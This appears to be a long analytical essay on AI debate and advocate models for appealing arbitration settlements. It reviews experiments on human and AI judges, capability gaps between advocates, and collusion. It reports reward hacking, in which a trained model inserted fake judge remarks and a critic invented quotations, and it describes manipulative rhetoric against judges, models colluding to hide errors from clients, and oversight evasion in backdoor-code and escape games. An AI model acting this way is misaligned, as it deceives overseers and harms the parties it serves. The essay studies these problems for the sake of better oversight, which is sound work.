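In their remedy, one debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, so an honest estimator does not have to find the false part. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to decide. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error, and gains more if the error was large. It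 can also gain by showing that the estimator's probabilities for the parts contradict its probability for the whole.

Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little, even though nobody finds the false part.

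An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the parts and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. A chain of 100 inferences that must all hold is not very stable, because a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certainly false. A conclusion drawn from many separate studies is more stable. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might use formal proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for less exact ones. In an appeal, that could mean using cross-examination to check the arbiter's arithmetic and an estimator to check its forecasts.

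The method rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. This is cautious in AI training, but in an appeal, rejecting a true argument always hurts someone. It causes a false reversal if B's advocate is the prover and must defend the settlement, and a missed error if A's advocate is the prover and must show the fault. The institution would therefore have to decide which mistake it prefers when it assigns the roles.

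The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so A or B could still get a wrong result in their own case. In theory, the estimator's effort need only be comparable to the prover's, but the proved upper bound on that effort grows about eightfold with each part added to a round, so provers would have to divide their claims into very few parts at a time.

### What advocates learn from the judge

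These results mostly assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Real advocate models would have to learn this from earlier rulings, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that opposition can hinder this learning. In one case the paper constructs, the winning argument depends on a detail of the judge's standard that can change unpredictably with every question. Debaters who each try to do as well as possible against the other can keep giving wrong answers in half of the rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the standard make at most one mistake.

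The judge's errors can also multiply. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of question, k wrong rulings can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the most mistakes that cooperating debaters would make while learning from perfect rulings. In ordinary machine learning with a few wrong labels, the number of extra mistakes stays much closer to k. A panel that sometimes rewarded a confident tone could therefore do lasting damage to the advocates that learn from it.

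Firm A still needs an advocate to oppose B's, since B has no reason to help A recover 5 units. But developers could train the two models together on old disputes with known answers, and have them oppose each other only in real appeals. The known answers would also give the advocates a guide to what is true besides a single panel's habits.

### When the disputed step is a value judgment

In the theory, the judge's answer at the last step counts as correct by definition. That is reasonable when the last step is checking whether 120 − 30 is 80, but harder to accept when it is deciding how much irrigation for one state is worth a given loss of fish for another. Skilled advocates can narrow thousands of terms to that question, but then the judge's own values determine the settlement.

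Advocates can still expose some faults in value judgments. If the arbiter valued a tonne of fish at 3 units in one clause and 5 in another, an advocate can point to both clauses, and the judge can see the conflict. An advocate can also show that the arbiter departed from a standard in the contract. If the contract has no standard, as when the firms never chose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, neither advocate can prove that its client's preferred formula is right.

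The judge should then be able to rule that the question has no answer yet and send it back to the parties. Irving and colleagues similarly propose that when a debate can't resolve a question, the judge should reward a debater that admits this and successfully defends the admission. They warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins. An advocate that wants this ruling should therefore have to show that the contract leaves the question open.

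### Errors that neither party wants to raise

Opposed advocates check each other only where their clients' interests conflict. Suppose the joint venture caused pollution that a nearby town will pay 10 units to clean up, and the arbiter wrongly omitted this cost. With B's disagreement point at 30, the settlement gives 45 to A and 55 to B. If the firms had to pay for the clean-up, only 90 units would remain and they would get 40 and 50, so each firm gains 5 units from the mistake.

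Each advocate serves its client best by not mentioning the error, so both can stay silent without colluding or even communicating. Cross-examination would not catch the error, because the judge checks only the steps that someone challenges. The economic argument also fails, because the firms have opposed interests in how to divide the total but a shared interest in making it look larger.

There might not even be an appeal, because the town is not a party and both firms are content. The arbitration rules could let outsiders appeal, or require a separate advocate for people a settlement is likely to affect. But someone would first have to notice that the settlement affected the town, and the two firms can't be relied on to say so. A rival AI reviewer or a human panel could check a random sample of unappealed settlements for harm to outsiders.

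## Advocate models: what experiments with human and AI judges found

The theory of debate assumes a judge who gets the last small step right. Researchers have tested ordinary people and fairly weak AI models in that role. People who hear two opposed AI advocates usually decide better than people who hear only one, but they still err too often to overrule a good arbiter based on the arguments alone. Results for AI judges depend heavily on the model.

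### Why hidden information helped early debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a similar set-up. Its judges became more accurate when skilled humans replaced weak AI models as debaters, but less accurate when skilled humans replaced them as single advisers.

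These debates helped partly by giving the judge evidence, since a judge who can't see the story learns something from every genuine quotation. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On those tasks, judges who saw a debate did not reliably do better than judges who answered alone.

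Appeals can resemble both the early and the later experiments. They resemble the early ones when A's advocate produces a letter the judge has never seen, and the later ones when both advocates and the judge look at the same 200 signs of B's commercial strength and dispute what they imply. The early successes are therefore better evidence about factual inputs than about forecasts.

### How often people are right after a debate

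In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading a single debate.

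Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned statement, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and 57.6% is far from reliable. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be no better than guessing. The judges started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. A judge who stopped trusting that belief and guessed would also have improved, so some of the 16-point gain may reflect doubt rather than understanding. Some judges probably did understand more, since confident answers were more often right. Among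 people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were correct.

Neither accuracy rate is high enough to justify overturning a good arbiter. If 200 of 1,000 appealed settlements were wrong, a judge who picked the right side 57.6% of the time would leave 424 wrong, and a judge who was right 75% of the time would leave 250 wrong. Like any weaker reviewer, the judge needs a specific fault to verify, such as the figure in B's letter.

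In an earlier experiment, described in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The AI debaters could cite reference sources that the researchers supplied. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser assigned a side at random. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when that adviser argued for the wrong one. The same could happen in an appeal where only firm A had an advocate.

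The single advisers in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes them easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a tougher comparison, a person who consults a leading model that is free to choose its own answer. None of the several forms of assistance it tested did better overall, and the researchers knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had. For an appeal, the equivalent comparison is a human panel advised by a rival AI reviewer, and no experiment with people has yet shown that advocate models would serve the panel better.

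### When an advocate plays on the judge's biases

An advocate may try to win with arguments that are persuasive but unsound. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much such arguments help. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: it kept returning to information presented early, used logical fallacies, added empty jargon or spoke at greater length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

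The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They worked for both true and false accusations. The sample was too small to show whether any single technique worked on its own. If A and B would otherwise each win half of their close appeals, A's advocate could win nearly 59% by using such techniques when B's did not.

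Six AI models first judged each manipulated debate, and Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. Because of this selection, an average piece of empty jargon would probably have less effect than the study found. But a party's advocate could select in the same way, by drafting fifty speeches, testing them on simulated judges and filing the one that worked best. The 8.6 points may therefore be a fair guide to what a determined advocate can gain if the other side doesn't do the same. Both sides never manipulated in the same debate, so the experiment can't show whether the effects would cancel out.

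Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a manipulation technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. A warning might help a judge, but people who notice manipulation may also differ from others in ways that explain the gap.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each story had a fixed order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and the first two may have been easier to judge. An appeal institution can still easily avoid the risk of an order effect by presenting A's argument first to half of a panel and B's first to the other half.

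Participants whose written explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on matters such as motive. As a further safeguard, an institution could require the judge to name the document or calculation behind each ruling. The study did not test whether this improves accuracy, but the institution could.

### What an AI judge does with a critic

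Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debate to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models changed little. All the large models still finished well above the human judges' 57.6%, which the paper's title does not suggest. Many of the facts were probably in the large models' training data, so they had less to learn from a debate, but no model's training data will include B's private prospects.

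*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of when an AI judge benefits from debate. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition the judge also read the solver's defence of its answer, and in the other it read both that defence and a critic's view. The researchers scored each judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had worked anything out for themselves.

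| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

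The critic helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting incorrect solutions and the judge checks its claims, but with only five pairings they treat this as a well-supported hypothesis. Planted errors could be used to test whether both conditions hold before an appeal.

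The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain. In the three successful pairings, removing the later replies left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases.

Unlike firm A's advocate, however, the critic in this study was free to agree with the solver. An objection from a critic that often agrees is itself a sign of an error. A's advocate would object to the settlement anyway, so the judge learns almost nothing from the objection until it examines the reason. The study therefore supports having a rival AI reviewer write a critique for the judge at least as much as it supports advocate models.

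### Letting the advocates agree

Two opposed models might also help a weak judge by resolving their own disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which two leading models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

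The judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read separate statements from two models that never interacted, so on average debate did worse than no exchange. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than cooperation.

The judge contributed little to the cooperative result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement is unlikely to catch such errors. Always following the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure did.

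The study assumed that both models were honestly looking for the right answer, but A's advocate works for A, and A would lose 5 units if the advocate dropped the objection to the 40. Cooperation seems better suited to preparing the appeal. With their clients' permission, the advocates could agree on which of ten thousand terms they accept, state the point that divides them on the rest, and argue only about that. If they can't agree on what that point is, the judge at least learns this before the hearing.

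### Training advocates to win

The advocates in most of these experiments followed written instructions and had no training in debate. Real advocate models would probably learn from wins and losses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early experiment with such training, but it again hid the text from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout.

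When the model's reward depended on the judge's opinion of its solution alone, it learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. These tricks did not appear when a critic trained alongside the model and earned its reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training with the true answers gave 77.3%.

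The researchers had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it won almost every case with long arguments that the judge overvalued. The researchers controlled this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. They warn that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them. A's advocate could likewise ignore an instruction to be candid if its developer had rewarded it only for winning. A 150-word limit would be hard to accept in a dispute about linked terms.

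Replies mattered more when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues made the judge answer in fewer than 50 words without working through the problem first. The critic then learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found that replies helped on coding and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues' judges may not have needed replies because the successful ones checked the critic's claims themselves. B's advocate should get a reply anyway, since most appealed settlements may well be correct and someone has to defend them.

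Arcadia Alignment also tested how much the critic's skill matters. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and selected those the judge rated highest, as a low-compute substitute for training. On coding problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques added no measurable benefit. The main experiments used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit.

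### What a real appeal would add

In all the experiments that measured accuracy, the researchers had an answer key. A settlement has an answer key for some points, such as the figure in a letter, but not for others, such as B's prospects without a deal. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) studied debates that had no known right answer. The researchers tried a jury of AI judges but set its verdicts aside because they couldn't establish whether the verdicts were accurate. An appeal institution could measure how well its judges catch planted factual errors, but a good score would be little evidence that they rule well on forecasts or fairness.

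The records in the experiments were also short. The two debaters in Carro and colleagues' study wrote at most 600 words between them, and the whole dispute fitted on a page or two. In an appeal with a ten-thousand-page record, the advocates would choose what the judge reads, and each could quote a true sentence while leaving out the paragraph that qualifies it. Long debates might give the opponent time to supply the missing context, or might just exhaust the judge.

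Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had little at stake, earning $4.50 plus 50 cents if they named the culprit. A professional arbitrator with a reputation to protect would read more carefully and could ask for more documents. But parties with millions at stake would also spend more to find arguments that persuade that arbitrator, so higher stakes would not necessarily make the rulings more accurate.

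No study has tested debaters that argue better than any human expert. Michael and colleagues saw an encouraging improvement with more skilled debaters, but they were comparing weak AI models with skilled people. They note that the best arguments on both sides may become too complex for the judge to follow. They also chose judges with no strong opinion on the question, whereas an experienced arbitrator may already have firm views about how joint ventures usually end.

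### Person, panel or AI as judge

A single person looks like a poor choice for weighing two plausible arguments, since people judging such disputes have been right about 58% to 70% of the time. But one person may be enough when the advocates narrow the dispute to a document or a line of arithmetic.

Several people do somewhat better if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers within small groups, weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate (33 of 72 groups) to 65.3% after it (47 of 72). The margin of error is again about 11 points. Discussion among the judges did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. A panel could therefore record each member's vote and confidence before deliberating. Adding members would improve its accuracy only slowly. If each member were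 right 57.6% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority on a panel of three would be right about 61% of the time, and it would take roughly 70 members to reach 90%.

AI panels need more care because discussion can make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had instructed some copies to hold false beliefs, so 49.0% is a poor measure of the model's normal ability. Copies in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and copies with the right answer gave way more often than copies with the wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges that used different models and personas. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, which fits the earlier finding that a group of correlated reviewers is equivalent to far fewer independent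 ones.

A single AI judge may well be more accurate than a person, provided it passes a test first. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges told to adopt human personas were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people. But a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started out equally accurate, but after the same kind of debate one became more accurate and the other less. A debate may also fail to correct a judge that starts with a bias. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards. The model may have been following its instructions, so a bias from training could behave differently. An institution could check this by showing judges known to favour large firms debates in which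 the small firm is right, and counting how many change their minds.

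## Capability parity: what happens when one side has the better advocate

In most debate experiments, both sides use the same model. Carro and colleagues, for instance, kept the debater constant and varied only the judge. In a real appeal, firm B may be able to afford a much better advocate than firm A. An appeal institution therefore has to decide how much capability parity (rough equality of skill and resources between the advocates) to require. Both advocates may also be weaker than the arbiter whose work they criticise, and a remedy for one gap can make the other worse.

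### How each gap distorts an appeal

Suppose the arbiter divides 100 units between A and B and gives A the correct 45, but only because ten small errors cancel out, five costing A one unit each and five costing B one unit each. A's advocate finds one of the errors that hurt A, and B's better advocate finds four of those that hurt B. The judge rules correctly on all five objections, so A gains 1 unit and loses 4, leaving A with 42 units and B with 58.

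The appeal made the settlement worse even though every ruling was right. A's weaker advocate missed most of the errors in B's favour, and B had no reason to raise them. Two equally poor advocates that found one error each would have left the shares at 45 and 55. If all ten errors had hurt A, skill would matter more than parity. B's better advocate could also defend an error that A had found, or persuade the judge to reverse a correct decision.

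If the arbiter is far more capable than both advocates, neither may find any of the ten errors. The judge then hears no serious objection and may conclude that the settlement is sound. This does little harm if the errors cancel out, but having equal advocates won't protect the parties against a bias that both advocates miss. For example, if the arbiter always overrates large firms' alternatives, small firms will keep losing.

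### What stronger agents gain in negotiations

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its owner could not intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

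For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Firm A might likewise lose an appeal without realising that its advocate was the reason, although with millions at stake it would presumably look harder than these participants did.

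A weaker agent can cost a seller more than a buyer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over cars, electronics and homes. Compared with negotiations between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weaker sellers received about 9.5% less on average, and the weakest received 14% less. Weaker buyers paid only about 2% more.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and told every agent to reject contracts that would lose its client money. The least capable group of models still agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Two older models that do not reason step by step before answering made nearly all of these mistakes.

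When both models came from the same company, the stronger one also took more of the surplus. GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from the larger GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52% when they swapped roles. Across companies, a model's general strength predicted its share poorly. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller.

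### From bargaining to argument

An appeal differs from a negotiation in ways that should protect the weaker side. A negotiator can lose money by conceding too early, whereas an advocate's client loses only if the judge agrees with the other side. The judge can also check facts, such as the figure in B's letter, while the price of a used bicycle has no right answer to check. But both tasks reward careful calculation and withholding damaging information. An appeal also rewards searching a long record, which these negotiations hardly tested, so their results may understate the advantage of a strong advocate.

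In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to an appeal. They simulated 30 real Chinese civil cases before an AI judge and scored each judgment by how well it matched the real one. Strengthening the plaintiff's instructions, with the same underlying model, raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff makes the claims and remedies more explicit.

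If that is right, an institution should worry most when the better advocate is defending the settlement. But the real plaintiffs may have won most of these cases, in which case anything that helped the simulated plaintiffs would have brought the judgments closer to the real ones. The sample is also small, and the same model served as judge and scorer. The detective-story debates are better evidence that a one-sided advantage matters, because rhetorical tricks used by one side moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

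### When the arbiter outclasses both advocates

Better systems make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked sound.

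Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, so shared blind spots may explain part of that drop. But Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly every checker. Using a better checker didn't help much on strong models' answers, where GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. If advocates caught 17% of a superhuman arbiter's errors, they would still miss about five in six, even if they were evenly matched.

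Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. Models played four kinds of game in which an overseer faced a system trying to defeat it. The researchers fitted lines to the results, then predicted the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points ahead, assuming the best possible chain of intermediate overseers.

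| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is mostly due to its higher baseline, since a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The study's predictions are also extrapolations to wider capability gaps than it tested, because its strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart.

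More importantly, the overseer in these debates is the judge, and the debaters are the systems it oversees. The 51.7% therefore applies to a weak judge facing strong debaters, not to a weak advocate looking for a strong arbiter's mistake. Backdoor Code is closer to the advocate's situation, and its detailed results are less discouraging than the 10%. Stronger models produced working sabotage more often, but their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models. However, Engels and colleagues note that much of the sabotage would have been obvious to a person, which is unlikely to be true of a superhuman arbiter's errors.

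### Ways to narrow the gaps

The simplest remedy is to require both sides to use the same model. This removes the largest difference, but each party still writes its own instructions. When Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% if the instructions made delay costly for the buyer, and 71% if they made it costly for the seller. Instructions about tone may matter less. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

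Equal computing budgets would stop one side from drafting fifty speeches while the other drafts one, but they would not make a weak model strong. A firm could also do work before the appeal, which an institution could hardly detect. Liang and Xu found that letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer did not change how the surplus was divided, but they appear to have done this for both sides, so their result doesn't show what an unequal budget does.

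A low cap would also hold back the better advocate, widening the gap between it and the arbiter. Strengthening the weaker side seems better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges did better when both debaters were stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that further debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Both experiments hid the source text from the judge, so part of the benefit may have come from better quotations.

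An institution could supply the weaker side with a strong advocate at public expense. It should probably do so by default, because the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market would have had little reason to ask for a better one. The advocate should come from a body that doesn't run the arbiter, since the operator has an interest in seeing settlements upheld. If B may still bring a private advocate, the public one will only narrow the gap.

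A minimum standard for advocates would be cheaper. Advocates could qualify by finding a set percentage of planted errors, and a simple program could recalculate a party's share before its advocate conceded a point. These checks would prevent blunders like the loss-making contracts, but they would not create parity, because GPT-5-mini rarely made such blunders and still got less than GPT-5.2.

The institution could also give the weaker side more time or an extra reply. Kenton and colleagues found that one more reply nearly made up for a weakened judge, but they did not test whether it does the same for a weakened debater. To decide which side needs help, the institution could have the two advocates argue old disputes twice, swapping sides the second time. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compares debaters this way so that neither gets credit for having the easier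 side. If B's advocate won 65% of these trial debates, A could get extra time until the results were closer to even.

None of this helps much if the arbiter is far more capable than both sides' advocates. Access to the arbiter's working seems more promising in that case. Like a human panel, the advocates could change one input at a time to see which estimates mattered, but they would still have to work out whether those estimates were wrong.

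### Identical or different advocates

Identical advocates give the parties parity, but they share blind spots and may find it easier to cooperate against their clients. Different advocates are less likely to miss the same things, but one will usually be better. This trade-off is most severe if the institution uses copies of the arbiter as advocates, which would match its ability but, as the medical-image test suggests, be unusually likely to accept its mistakes.

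However, giving the two sides different models helps less than one might expect, because an advocate reports only the errors that hurt its client. Suppose a settlement contains ten misread documents and ten bad forecasts, and five of each hurt A while the other five hurt B. One model finds every misread document but no bad forecasts, and another does the reverse.

If both firms use the document model, the judge learns of ten errors. If A uses the document model and B uses the forecasting model, the judge still learns of only ten. B's advocate detects the five bad forecasts that hurt A, but it has no reason to report them. If each firm uses both models, the judge learns of all 20.

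It may therefore be best for both sides to have the same mixed team. This gives them parity and covers more kinds of error, at roughly twice the cost. The gain would be smaller in practice, because today's models share many of their errors even across companies, and each model would still face a copy of itself on the other side. Compared with identical single advocates, different ones would at least expose some of the bad forecasts, and the arbiter's developer could then look for the cause.

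Finding two different models that are equally good is hard. In Liang and Xu's study, the flagship models performed very differently against one another, and their results depended on the role each played. An institution would have to test models for parity in appeals themselves rather than rely on general rankings.

### Does the truth make up for a weaker advocate?

Modest gaps in capability between advocates might not matter if the truth is easier to defend. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the idea that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments. The theory of doubly-efficient debate supports this for problems that break into checkable steps, where the honest side can win even with far less computing power than its opponent.

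In experiments reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they already believed, but their arguments against those beliefs scored higher for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards good writing could therefore be misled.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had AI advisers try to change people's answers to questions about science, logic and probability. When an adviser disagreed with a participant, it succeeded 81% of the time if it was defending the right answer and 71% if it was defending the wrong one. The right answer's advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It came almost entirely from people who were already right and sure of it,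 and a judge reviewing a superhuman arbiter's forecast will seldom be in that position.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. GPT-5 won people over 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, while humans won them over 65% of the time when they argued for the right one. GPT-5's greater skill thus nearly cancelled the advantage of being right. But each participant heard only one adviser, and an opponent might have exposed GPT-5's false claims.

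Researchers could stage appeals with planted errors and pair advocates of increasingly unequal strength to find the gap at which a stronger advocate for the wrong position wins as often as a weaker one for the right position. Each pair would argue every case twice, with the stronger advocate defending the correct position once and the error once. Some cases should depend on documents and others on forecasts that leave the judge unsure. The advocates should also have to find the errors themselves. If researchers supplied the arguments, the experiment would miss the harm from valid objections that nobody raises, as in the example with ten errors, where A lost 3 units even though the judge made no mistakes.

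## Collusion between models that should check each other

Rival AI reviewers and advocate models protect the parties only if they check or oppose each other. They collude when they cooperate against the interests of those they serve. In firm A's appeal, A's advocate would be colluding if it had information showing that B's disagreement point was 30 but let the arbiter's figure of 40 stand in return for a favour from B's advocate.

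Collusion can look the same to an observer as honest agreement or shared error, because in all three cases nobody disputes the figure of 40 units. If B's letter does offer 40 units, A's advocate is right to drop the objection. If both advocates misread the letter, they have made a shared error, which requires no cooperation and is common among today's models.

To try to tell shared error from collusion, an institution could rerun the appeal with a fresh copy of A's advocate, no contact with B's, and a large reward for any error the judge confirms. The fresh copy will probably repeat a misreading of the letter, but the reward gives it a reason to report an error that the first copy withheld. The test would fail if the model valued future favours more than the reward.

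### Who could collude, and for what

A model has no money of its own, so its "gain" is whatever its training taught it to pursue, such as a high win rate or low use of computing time. The company that runs it may gain too.

| Who colludes | What they would do | What each could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter and AI reviewer | The reviewer upholds settlements without checking them | The arbiter keeps its reputation for accuracy; the reviewer saves work, and gets the same leniency if they swap roles in another case |
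| A's advocate and B's advocate | Each leaves out strong objections in some cases | Both save effort, and each still wins its share of appeals |
| One party's advocate and the arbiter | The advocate stays silent about some of the arbiter's errors | The arbiter avoids reversals; the advocate's clients get better settlements in other cases |

The two advocates could make a deal even though firm A gains whatever firm B loses, because the same two models may meet in hundreds of appeals. Suppose A's advocate lets a 5-unit error against firm A stand, and B's advocate does the same to a client it represents in a later appeal. Each model has then won one appeal and lost one without searching ten thousand pages, and each of the two clients has lost 5 units.

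### Lawyers who settle at their clients' expense

Human advocates sometimes make a similar trade in American class actions, where lawyers sue on behalf of many people who rarely follow the case. A defendant willing to pay $8 million in total has little reason to care how much goes to the lawyers, so it may offer them a generous fee if they accept less for their clients.

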